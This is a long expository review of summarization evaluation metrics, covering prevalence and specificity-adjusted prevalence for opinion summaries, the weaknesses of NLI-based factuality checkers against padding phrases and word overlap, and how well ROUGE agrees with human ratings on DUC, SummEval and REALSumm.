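One of Malon's experiments may show this effect. He used a language model to rewrite the reviews in simpler sentences before giving them to the summarization systems. COOP's prevalence rose from 0.20 to 0.24, matching the human summaries, and its summaries went from 3.3 to 4.8 sentences on average with almost no change in total length. CopyCat also improved, from 0.18 to 0.22, but wrote hardly any more sentences, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation. Prevalence for the random extracts fell to between 0.16 and 0.17. Malon points out that the original review is no longer guaranteed to support a rewritten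 sentence.

Averaging also penalizes summaries that mention rare but serious problems. Malon gives the example of a product that catches fire. If one reviewer in 500 reports a fire, a sentence about it has a prevalence of 0.002, and including it will almost certainly lower the summary's score. He suggests searching the reviews for such risks separately.

Malon warns that the triviality mask offers only "some protection" against generic statements, because a statement can be uninformative without following from the trivial sentence. He advises researchers to supplement prevalence with human ratings of informativeness and redundancy.

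### The 72% sentence

The following year, Hosking and colleagues showed how much that warning mattered. On SPACE, the statement "The rooms are clean and comfortable" had a prevalence of 72%, compared with 48.3% for the best real system in their main comparison and 44.3% for the reference summaries.

The 72% may be somewhat inflated. Under the standard Malon gave his judges, a guest has to mention both cleanliness and comfort to support this sentence, and it would be surprising if 72 guests in 100 did. Hosking and colleagues also used a different NLI model, an ALBERT model trained on VitaminC, so their scores are not on the same scale as Malon's.

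But if the count is right, the sentence reports the majority view, and prevalence has measured what Malon designed it to measure. The sentence still fails as a complete summary because it omits everything else that guests cared about and is equally true of many other hotels.

CopyCat, the system that reached 48.3%, shows that real summaries can score well in much the same way. It cannot take in long inputs, so Hosking and colleagues gave it only eight of each hotel's 100 reviews, chosen at random. It still had the highest prevalence in the main comparison, ahead of systems that used all 100. Its summary of the Hotel Saint Christophe in Paris says that the hotel was very clean, the staff very helpful and the location perfect. It is easy to guess, without reading the other 92 reviews, that most guests would agree.

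### Subtracting genericness

Hosking and colleagues repaired the second fault, the lack of any comparison between hotels. They defined the genericness of a summary as the average share of other hotels' summaries that support each of its sentences, again according to an NLI model. They then subtracted half of it:

SAP = prevalence − 0.5 × genericness

Specificity-adjusted prevalence (SAP) became the paper's primary metric. An opinion that is common in a hotel's reviews still earns credit, but less if the summaries of other hotels express it too.

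Hosking and colleagues' own system, HIRO, groups review sentences by meaning and picks out the groups that are unusually common for one hotel. In the HIRO-doc version, a language model, Mistral 7B, then writes a summary from all of those groups at once. The table also includes LexRank, an older method that copies the sentences most central to a set of texts. Hosking and colleagues published the figures for prevalence, genericness and SAP at a weight of 0.5, except in the top row, where they published only the 72. The other figures in the table are calculated.

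| Summary on SPACE | Prevalence | Genericness | SAP, weight 0.25 | SAP, weight 0.5 | SAP, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rooms are clean and comfortable" | 72 | 100 | 47 | 22 | −3 |
| CopyCat | 48.3 | 70.9 | 30.6 | 12.9 | −4.9 |
| References | 44.3 | 50.2 | 31.8 | 19.2 | 6.7 |
| HIRO-doc | 44.0 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 29.6 | 22.4 |
| LexRank | 18.2 | 4.4 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| Random review | 18.0 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 8.6 |

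The correction works as intended for CopyCat and HIRO-doc. CopyCat scores about four points higher on prevalence, but its summaries are so similar to each other that HIRO-doc leads by almost 17 points on SAP. HIRO-doc's summary of the Hotel Saint Christophe places it in the Latin Quarter and mentions Notre-Dame and the small rooms, which is much more useful to someone choosing a hotel in Paris.

The SAP adjustment does not fix the problem with the sentence that prompted it. If every hotel gets the summary "The rooms are clean and comfortable", then every other hotel's summary supports it, so its genericness is 100 and it receives the largest possible penalty. Its SAP is still 72 − 0.5 × 100 = 22, almost three points above the references. In the main comparison, only Mistral 7B working directly from reviews, at 24.2, and the three versions of HIRO score higher.

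A distinctive fact can easily score lower than this sentence. Suppose that 20 of 100 guests mention the free parking and that no other hotel's summary does. "Parking is free" then has a SAP of 20, two points less than the constant summary. Because SAP is an average over sentences, adding that sentence to a summary with a higher SAP would lower the score, just as adding an uncommon opinion lowers prevalence. Like prevalence, SAP does not penalize omissions.

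### Why half?

Hosking and colleagues describe the weight as a constant that balances prevalence against specificity, and they chose 0.5 because readers may accept some overlap between summaries. That is a good reason to set the weight below 1, but not to choose 0.5 in particular.

The choice makes a large difference. At a weight of 0.25, the constant summary beats everything else in the table by at least ten points. At 0.75 it falls below zero, but the references then score lower than a random review. One might hope to find a weight somewhere in between that puts the references above both the constant summary and LexRank, whose prevalence is no better than a random review's. Such a weight exists, but only between about 0.56 and 0.57. (The references pass the constant summary when 44.3 − 50.2w exceeds 72 − 100w, and fall behind LexRank when it drops below 18.2 − 4.4w.)

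HIRO-doc's lead depends less on the weight. It scores higher than the constant summary at any weight above 0.39, and higher than LexRank at weights up to about 1.06. The choice of exactly 0.5 therefore affects the ranking of the references, but not the finding that HIRO-doc balances the two qualities better than CopyCat.

A deeper problem with subtracting genericness from prevalence is that prevalence is a percentage of reviews, while genericness is a percentage of summaries. Summaries tend to collect general opinions, so a summary of another hotel may support a sentence that many reviews of the right hotel never mention. CopyCat's sentences are supported by 48.3% of the hotel's reviews but 70.9% of the other summaries. On AmaSum, a dataset of product reviews, the figures for COOP are 18.8% and 30.3%. A point of genericness and a point of prevalence do not measure the same amount of agreement,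 so there is no natural way to weight one against the other.

### Whose summaries count as the others?

The definition refers only to summaries "from other entities" and doesn't specify who wrote them. Hosking and colleagues probably compare each system's summary of one hotel with the same system's summaries of the other hotels. They justify the weight by mentioning overlap between generated summaries, and they describe the outputs of CopyCat and COOP as "very similar to each other". The instructions with their code are also for scoring one model's output at a time, although the calculation itself is in a separate library.

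On this reading, 18.0% of the reviews of the same hotel support a sentence from a random review, compared with 12.5% of randomly chosen reviews of other hotels. Leaving aside the masks, roughly two-thirds of the agreement that prevalence counts would remain if the reviews were of other hotels.

Comparing a system's summaries with each other also means that the same sentence can get different scores depending on which system wrote it. Praise for a hotel's clean rooms gets the full penalty if the system praises clean rooms in every summary, but it does not count as generic if the system's summaries of other hotels discuss parking, breakfast or location instead.

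A system could exploit this without reading any reviews. It could take five stock sentences that don't imply one another, about clean rooms, friendly staff, a good location and so on, and use each as the whole summary for five of the 25 hotels in SPACE's test set. Every summary would then match four of the 24 others, so genericness would be 4 ÷ 24, or 17%, and the penalty would be about 8 points. The stock sentences would need an average prevalence of only 38% to beat HIRO-doc's 29.6. That does not look difficult, since the sentence about clean and comfortable rooms reaches 72%, but each summary would be no more informative than one stock sentence used for every hotel.

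Names may have a similar effect. In another version of HIRO's summary of the Hotel Saint Christophe, five of the six sentences include the hotel's name. A summary of a different hotel should not entail that the Hotel Saint Christophe has friendly staff, even if it says that the other hotel does. Adding the name could therefore make a generic sentence look specific. It might also lower prevalence, because guests seldom name the hotel in their reviews, and the net effect would depend on how the NLI model handles names. Removing names before scoring would prevent them from affecting the score.

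HIRO has another advantage under SAP, which rewards opinions that are common at one hotel and rare elsewhere, because HIRO selects content on nearly the same principle. Apart from a smoothing constant, it ranks each group of sentences by its popularity at one hotel divided by its average popularity at all hotels. For example, if 30% of a hotel's reviews mention the beach and the average is 5%, the ratio is 6. If 70% mention clean rooms and the average is 65%, the ratio is only about 1.1, so HIRO is much more likely to mention the beach. This is a sensible way to choose content, but it also means that HIRO should do well on SAP. The SAP results confirm that HIRO does what its designers intended, but they are weaker evidence that its summaries are better. Crowdworkers' preference for HIRO-doc is stronger evidence of that.

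The results on AmaSum give a further reason for caution. A single random review, which Hosking and colleagues included as a lower bound, has a SAP of 12.3. That is better than HIRO-doc at 10.6, the references at 5.8 and every other system in the main comparison except the version of HIRO that copies sentences. The random review probably benefits from being compared with other random reviews, which are full of personal details and seldom support one another. Its genericness on AmaSum is only 8.0, even though the paper's example, a review of headphones, begins with "Excellent" and ends with "Highly recommend it!"

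Comparing each summary with the other hotels' reviews instead of their summaries, and subtracting the whole percentage instead of half, would avoid several of these problems. Both terms would then count reviews, and a system could not change its penalty by varying its own output. A summary repeated for every hotel would average exactly zero, because its average support would be the same at the right hotel and at the wrong ones. Five stock sentences assigned at random would do no better on average.

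However, "The rooms are clean" would then score zero for a clean hotel in a collection of equally clean hotels, even though many guests would want to know it. Hosking and colleagues want a summary both to report common opinions and to help a reader compare hotels. When guests say much the same about every hotel, these aims conflict whatever weight is chosen.

### Newer measures of agreement among reviewers

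Counting reviews has not become standard practice. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) uses G-Eval, a method in which a language model scores text according to written instructions. Under the instructions for hotels, the model must judge how accurately a summary reflects the overall opinions in the reviews, but the score it gives is the percentage of the summary's opinions that the reviews clearly support. Like precision, this percentage counts the summary's opinions rather than the reviewers who share them, so "The rooms are clean and comfortable" could score 100% at almost any decent hotel.

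*OpinioRAG* (2025) has separate scales from 1 to 5 for redundancy, sentiment and faithfulness. The faithfulness score is based on whether an expert's summary supports the claims, so it reflects common opinion only as well as that summary does. It therefore relies on reference summaries again, which Malon wanted to avoid.

Another approach is to ask people to rate specificity directly. For *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three experienced raters scored 14 machine-written summaries of each of 50 products on seven dimensions, including faithfulness and specificity. Separate scores can show that a summary is faithful but vague, which a single score for support obscures. Specificity is harder to rate consistently, though. In the first round, agreement was lowest for specificity, at 0.61, and highest for faithfulness, at 0.79. After the raters discussed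 their larger differences, agreement rose to 0.84 for specificity and 0.91 for faithfulness.

The recent measure most similar to prevalence is "prevalence calibration", one of five criteria that Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used to evaluate summaries of film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. GPT-4.1 scores each summary from 1 to 10 on how accurately it reflects how common the different opinions are. About 40% of the films in their collection had critics who openly disagreed on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting.

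This change would let a calibrated summary say that most critics admired the acting and a few found it wooden, and receive full credit for both claims. Under Malon's formula, a complaint from one reviewer in eight earns 0.125 however carefully the summary words it, so leaving out minority opinions can raise a summary's average score.

However, the new criterion does not count the supporting reviews. A reader can check Malon's score by looking at which reviews the NLI model accepted, as with the camera handle, but a score of 7 out of 10 comes with nothing to check. It is also unclear how far GPT-4.1 distinguishes prevalence from the other criteria. In all 19 combinations of method and model that Aghaebe and colleagues tested, the prevalence score fell between the scores for covering the important opinions and for preserving disagreement. This may be because summaries that are good in one respect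 are also good in the others, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4.1 had formed one general impression of each summary and adjusted it slightly for each question.

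## Raising factuality scores with sentences that say nothing

"The hotel was a building" scores well because hotel reviews support it. Some metrics also give high scores to text that makes no claim for a source to support. Ramprasad and Wallace give an example with MiniCheck, a small language model trained to check claims against documents. MiniCheck scored the sentence "Water exhibits a phenomenon known as 'structural memory'" at 0.005 out of 1. Adding the words "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49.

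MiniCheck was one of six metrics in their study, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv were the oldest. UniEval uses a fine-tuned language model to answer a yes-or-no question about the summary. AlignScore splits the source and summary into pieces and uses a model trained on several related tasks to score how well they match. ChatGPT-DA is only a prompt for a general-purpose model (GPT-4o-mini in this study) to rate how consistent the summary is with the source.

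### Two phrases for every summary

Ramprasad and Wallace searched for a phrase that might raise scores by finding word pairs that were unusually common in the fifth of summaries each metric scored highest. Their list of 100 pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "The document discusses". They wrote a second phrase asserting that the summary was accurate, and varied its wording slightly between metrics. The version for SummaC-Conv was "The summary entails the information the document discusses." This gets entailment backwards, since the document should entail the summary, but in one example SummaC-Conv scored it 0.99.

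Replacing the whole summary with a fixed phrase raised the score by more than 0.2 on average for SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a phrase after the original summary raised it by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and summaries from small ones, such as Mistral-7B.

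### How much of the gain is averaging?

Much of the gain from adding a phrase probably comes from averaging over sentences, which lets padding raise a SummaC score. The table shows one example for each metric. The last column is the average of the scores for the original sentence and the phrase. Ramprasad and Wallace picked examples with large effects, so the sizes are not typical.

| Metric | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
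|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, averaging the phrase's score with the summary's accounts for the whole increase, and it could account for most of the overall result. If a phrase scores 0.2 to 0.3 more than a one-sentence summary, averaging the two gives a gain of 0.1 to 0.15. One-sentence texts were common in the study because LLM-AggreFact, one of its main test collections, mostly treats each sentence as a separate claim (Godbole and Jia, 2025, *Verify with Caution*). For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined text scores well above the average of the two, so the phrase may also have changed how the model scored the words next to it.

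The scores for the phrases alone are therefore the stronger evidence. "The document discusses" scored 0.98 with nothing else to average, so that score has to come from the model.

SummaC became less accurate when Laban and colleagues replaced the average with the minimum, and the human labels may be part of the reason. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five language models judge summaries from four benchmarks sentence by sentence, then compared the results with the human label for each whole summary. On two benchmarks, for all five models, the mean of the sentence judgements correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. People seem to call a summary faithful when most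 of it is, so a metric that averages can agree with them better without being better at detecting unsupported sentences.

### A mistake that a better model could fix

"The hotel was a building" and "The document discusses" both score high, but for different reasons. Even a perfect NLI model would give the hotel sentence a high score, because the metric rewards any entailed sentence, however trivial. But it would give "The document discusses" an entailment probability close to 0. That phrase scores high because of a surface pattern the model learned in training, which a better model could avoid.

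Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, call a sentence vacuous if a checker accepts it when given only the question as evidence. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger and newer version of MiniCheck, to check answers that the language model Qwen3.5-9B wrote to a set of questions called ASQA. The checker classified 21.5% of the sentences as vacuous. Some of those classifications may be mistakes, but a checker is right to accept "The song was released".

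Ramprasad and Wallace did not establish why these phrases affect the models' scores. Models trained on artificial errors, such as a changed name or number, may learn to treat the absence of any mismatch as a sign of consistency, and "The document discusses" has no name or number that could be wrong. Another possibility is that the phrase tends to appear in vague summaries, which are usually well supported, so the models learned to associate it with consistency.

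Even a perfect model would not stop padding, because a developer could replace the empty phrase with a true sentence copied from the source.

### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested copied sentences, as part of a broader comparison. They took faulty summaries from GenAudit, a dataset that pairs each one with a version in which a person corrected the errors and changed little else. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the faulty summaries in eight ways meant to leave the errors in place, including paraphrasing, shuffling the sentences and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's score should rise for the corrected version and barely change for the other edits.

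ChatGPT-DA was the only metric whose scores consistently rose when people corrected errors without rising too much when harmless text was added. Correcting errors produced no meaningful gain in QuestEval or SummaC-Conv scores, though adding an empty phrase had raised SummaC-Conv scores by more than 0.2. For every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, adding a source sentence raised the score too much, in many cases by at least as much as a real correction did.

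Averaging alone cannot explain that last result. Suppose a perfect model scores a summary of n sentences, and the average is s. Correcting every error raises the score to 1, a gain of 1 − s. Adding one supported sentence gives a gain of only

(1 − s) ÷ (n + 1)

which is at most half as much. For example, if one of four sentences is false, the summary scores 0.75. Correcting it adds 0.25, and copying in a source sentence adds 0.05. When the copied sentence gains as much as the correction, the model must also be giving too little credit for the correction, or the correction must be incomplete.

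The study also found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when an edit added a negation without changing the meaning. One example replaced "mistakenly believed" with "did not realize", with a second "not" later in the sentence.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated seven of the eight edits on human-written summaries of long documents, this time with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. These are the average scores for summaries of legal judgments:

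| Metric | Original | Source sentence added | Negations introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Adding a source sentence to the summary again raised the scores from SummaC-Conv and AlignScore. With MiniCheck, a newer metric, it lowered the score on legal texts but raised it from 0.32 to 0.39 on computer science papers, so padding can still raise MiniCheck's scores on some texts.

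The large drops for negation are less convincing. Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to compare the edited summaries with the originals, and it flagged 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradictions, against 3% or less for every other edit. They argue that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences appear to conflict with the original. But one of their examples, from the science papers, changes a statement that certain programs learn from observations into "Data-driven neural solvers do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and a metric should lower its score for that change. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of their edits by hand, so their result for negation may have the same problem.

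Mujahid and colleagues did not test the fixed phrases, so their study leaves open how the newer MiniCheck would score "The document discusses".

### Word overlap

There is earlier evidence that such metrics rely on surface patterns. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE, with the human ratings in SummEval and with density, which is roughly the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

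Metrics for chatbot replies followed a similar pattern with length and with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On one set of conversations, scores from the metric USL-H had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with reply length. The pattern was less consistent than for summaries, and on another set USL-H gave longer replies lower scores.

Copied text is more likely to be supported, so even a perfect metric would correlate with overlap to some extent. In human annotations that Pham and colleagues analysed, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. The correlation becomes a problem when all the systems copy about equally little, because overlap then can't distinguish between them.

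Durmus and colleagues tested this by checking whether each metric agreed with human raters about which of two systems was more faithful. They then repeated the test using only systems that, like the best abstractive ones, copied little and had human faithfulness scores above 4.5 out of 5. The last row of the table shows their proposed remedy.

| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly, all systems | Pairs ranked correctly, abstractive and faithful systems |
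|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both metrics did worse than chance on the systems that mattered most. These systems are only some of the 16 in SummEval, so the exact percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

As a remedy, Durmus and colleagues trained a model on FactCC's data with an extra component that predicted density from the model's internal representation of the text. They reversed the training signal from that component, so the main model learned to judge faithfulness while making density hard to predict. Its correlation with density fell to 0.28, and it ranked 59.2% of the restricted pairs correctly, compared with 27.7% for the same base model without the extra component. This supports the idea that better training can reduce a learned weakness, although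 59.2% is still not much better than guessing.

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for the same dependence by sorting examples by difficulty. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, including shared word pairs, shared names and the lengths of the two texts. An example counted as easy if the network's prediction was correct and confident, hard if it was wrong and not especially uncertain, and medium otherwise. All six metrics did best on the easy examples. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on both medium and hard examples, while the newer metrics mostly held up on medium examples but did poorly on hard ones.

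This is consistent with the network relying on surface features, but some of the hard examples may be mislabelled. If a summary's surface features correctly suggest an error that the human annotator missed, the network appears to be confidently wrong and the example counts as hard. Zhang and colleagues found such labels in the part of LLM-AggreFact that excludes CNN articles. There, 40% of the longer summaries labelled faithful had a sentence that all five of their language models rejected. An annotator reviewed 28 of the rejected sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful.

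Stronger checkers still depend on word overlap with the source. Godbole and Jia tested five checkers, including GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also wrongly rejected a larger share of supported claims when the wording was far from the source. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a single wrong word in a copied sentence is hard for anyone to spot.

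### Are the altered summaries a fair test?

One could object that the metrics were never trained on text like these fixed phrases, so their scores for it mean little. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as measures of consistency between any document and any summary, so it is unclear what would count as an unusual input.

Their reply is convincing when people have an incentive to exploit the metric, as on a public leaderboard. It is less relevant to past comparisons of systems that wrote nothing like "The document discusses". The case against using these metrics on ordinary summaries depends more on the results of Durmus and colleagues and of Godbole and Jia, who scored texts as the systems wrote them.

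### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

The fixed phrases hardly changed ChatGPT-DA's scores. But a general-purpose model may judge a summary by facts it learned in training instead of by the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs factual claims from Wikipedia with false versions and includes source documents rewritten to agree with the false versions. A summary of a rewritten document was supported only if it repeated the false claim instead of stating the real fact.

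GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the sources were accurate and in 3.1% when they were false. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also narrower with false sources. Reversals were still rare, so for most news articles this seems a smaller problem than a metric that rewards empty phrases. It matters more for fiction, or for reports of things that changed after the model was trained.

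A metric's ability to detect errors is also different from its ability to avoid rewarding empty phrases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on correct answers to questions and four increasingly inaccurate versions of each. Metrics that split an answer into claims and checked each one tracked the inaccuracy better than models prompted to judge the whole answer. The study compared answers with a correct answer instead of a source document, so the result may not carry over fully to summaries.

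Newer models seem to rely less on what they already know. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models mark answers according to an answer key, then replaced the key with wrong answers. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 percentage points, to about the level of guessing, while GPT-5's fell by 2.3. Size alone did not help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning before answering may matter more, since Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points while a version of the same size that reasons first lost 13.8.

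## How well ROUGE agrees with human ratings

The metrics covered so far mostly check a summary against its source. ROUGE instead compares it with a human-written reference summary, so a summary that omits everything the writer included scores badly. But ROUGE compares words rather than meanings, and its rankings often differ from those of human raters.

### Counting shared words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of metrics under the name "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation". Researchers mostly report three of them. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. With n-gram as the general term for a sequence of n words, the formulas are:

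recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Repetition earns nothing extra. If "the" appears twice in the reference and five times in the summary, it counts as two matches.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

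recall = length of LCS ÷ words in the reference

precision = length of LCS ÷ words in the summary

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Adding words to a summary cannot lower its recall, but this did little harm in Lin's experiments because each task set a target length. Later studies often use F1, which penalizes padding.

Suppose the reference is "The rooms were small and noisy."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
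|---|---|---|---|
| "The rooms were large and noisy." | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| "Noisy and small were the rooms." | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "Guests complained of cramped bedrooms and constant noise." | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

The first summary gets the size of the rooms wrong but shares five of its six words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. The third is a faithful paraphrase but shares only the word "and" with the reference. Its recall is 1 ÷ 6 and its precision is 1 ÷ 8, so its F1 is 0.14.

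ROUGE's usual options don't help. Stemming strips word endings but still gives "noisy" and "noise" different stems. Ignoring stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "and") lowers the false summary's ROUGE-1 score to 0.67, but the paraphrase then scores 0.

Single sentences are a harsh test, though, and most studies have measured how well ROUGE ranks whole systems.

### High correlations on early news tasks

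Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation of summarization systems sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Human judges had estimated how much of the content of one human-written summary each machine-written summary covered. Lin averaged the human scores and the ROUGE scores for each system, then calculated Pearson's correlation between the two sets of averages. This correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. All the coefficients below are therefore at the system level, and they use one reference per source, with no stemming and no words removed.

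| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
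| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The top row shows ROUGE's best case. Agreement was much weaker when systems summarized several articles at once. Lin suggested that the judges had rated too few of those summaries to give stable averages. Another likely reason is that there are more ways to write a good summary of several articles than of one, so a single reference is a poorer standard.

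The settings also had a large effect on the correlation. Removing stopwords raised the ROUGE-1 correlation in the bottom row from 0.48 to 0.86. On another 2002 task, with 10-word summaries of several articles, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.49, although only six systems took part. Lin tried 17 versions of ROUGE, each with and without stemming and stopwords. With so many combinations, one will probably correlate well with the human scores on any given task, but nobody can know which one before collecting those scores. The range of settings also makes it hard to compare ROUGE scores from different papers.

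The DUC judges, like ROUGE, compared each summary with a human-written one. A high correlation therefore shows that summaries sharing more words with a reference also tend to share more of its content. If the reference left out something important, both the judges and ROUGE would have penalized a system for including it.

Results on news may not carry over to other kinds of text. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, found ROUGE unreliable for summaries of scientific papers. A 2006 paper by Callison-Burch and colleagues, which critics sometimes cite against ROUGE, is only indirect evidence because it studied BLEU, a precision-based metric for machine translation.

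### SummEval and REALSumm

By 2020, summarization systems had changed a lot, and two groups collected new human ratings to check whether the metrics still worked. Both used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles in which the bullet points published with each article serve as the reference summary.

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues scored the systems with ROUGE using 11 references per article, the original and 10 more. They calculated the system-level Kendall's tau between these scores and the experts' ratings. The last row of the table is for density, which measures how much a summary copies from its source.

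| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

If there are no ties, the share of system pairs that a metric orders correctly is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. For relevance, that is about 71% for ROUGE-1 and 62% for ROUGE-L, compared with 50% for guessing.

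Relevance is the rating closest to what ROUGE should measure, but ROUGE-2 agreed with the relevance ratings no better than density, which doesn't use references. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 agreed best with the consistency ratings, although they weren't designed to measure consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the systems copied heavily from the articles. Copied text is nearly always consistent with its source, and it may also share more word sequences with the references.

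LEAD-3 and Bottom-Up show how far ROUGE and the experts could differ. LEAD-3 copies the first three sentences of an article, while Bottom-Up is a neural network that writes an abstractive summary.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 | 39.9 | 17.5 | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 18.7 | 38.2 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |

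All three versions of ROUGE favour Bottom-Up, but the experts preferred LEAD-3 on every dimension.

ROUGE did better on the other collection, REALSumm. For *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) gathered summaries that 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, produced for 100 articles. They broke each reference into an average of about ten short facts, and four crowdworkers marked which of these a reader could infer from each summary.

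In their example, the reference reports a football match in which Bayern Munich beat Porto, and yields 13 facts. The workers found seven of them in a summary by the system BART, including the score and the day of the match. They did not find the manager's name or the megaphone one player used to lead the celebrations. BART's summary also named the stadium, but that earned no credit because the reference doesn't mention it.

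ROUGE-2 agreed with human ratings better than the other seven metrics that Bhandari and colleagues tested across all 25 systems. Deutsch and colleagues later measured ROUGE's system-level Kendall's tau at 0.73 on REALSumm and 0.45 on SummEval's relevance ratings, which means it ordered roughly 87% and 72% of system pairs the same way the human ratings did.

ROUGE did much better on REALSumm than on SummEval, although both collections use the same kind of news. Deutsch and colleagues point to the choice of articles. Fabbri and colleagues picked SummEval's articles at random, but Bhandari and colleagues used metric scores to pick articles for REALSumm that ranged from easy to difficult, and a mix of good and bad summaries is easier to score. The human task probably mattered at least as much. REALSumm's workers looked only for facts from the reference, as the DUC judges had, whereas SummEval's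 raters judged whether a summary had selected the important content of the article. ROUGE seems to substitute fairly well for a person comparing a summary with a reference, but less well for a person comparing it with the source.

On SummEval, ROUGE-1 agrees with human ratings less closely for individual summaries than for systems, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.3 at the summary level and about 0.6 at the system level. In REALSumm, however, most metrics agreed with human ratings more closely for individual extractive summaries than for extractive systems.

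### How uncertain are these coefficients?

A correlation across 16 systems could easily have been different with another 16. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) used bootstrapping to estimate how different. They drew systems and articles at random from the collection, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the original size, then recalculated the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

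For ROUGE-2 on SummEval's relevance ratings, the system-level tau ranged from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore put as few as 8% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, or as many as 54%, which is worse than guessing. Deutsch and colleagues think the true value is probably not near either extreme, because most of the resampled results were not. On a 2008 collection with 58 systems, the range was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

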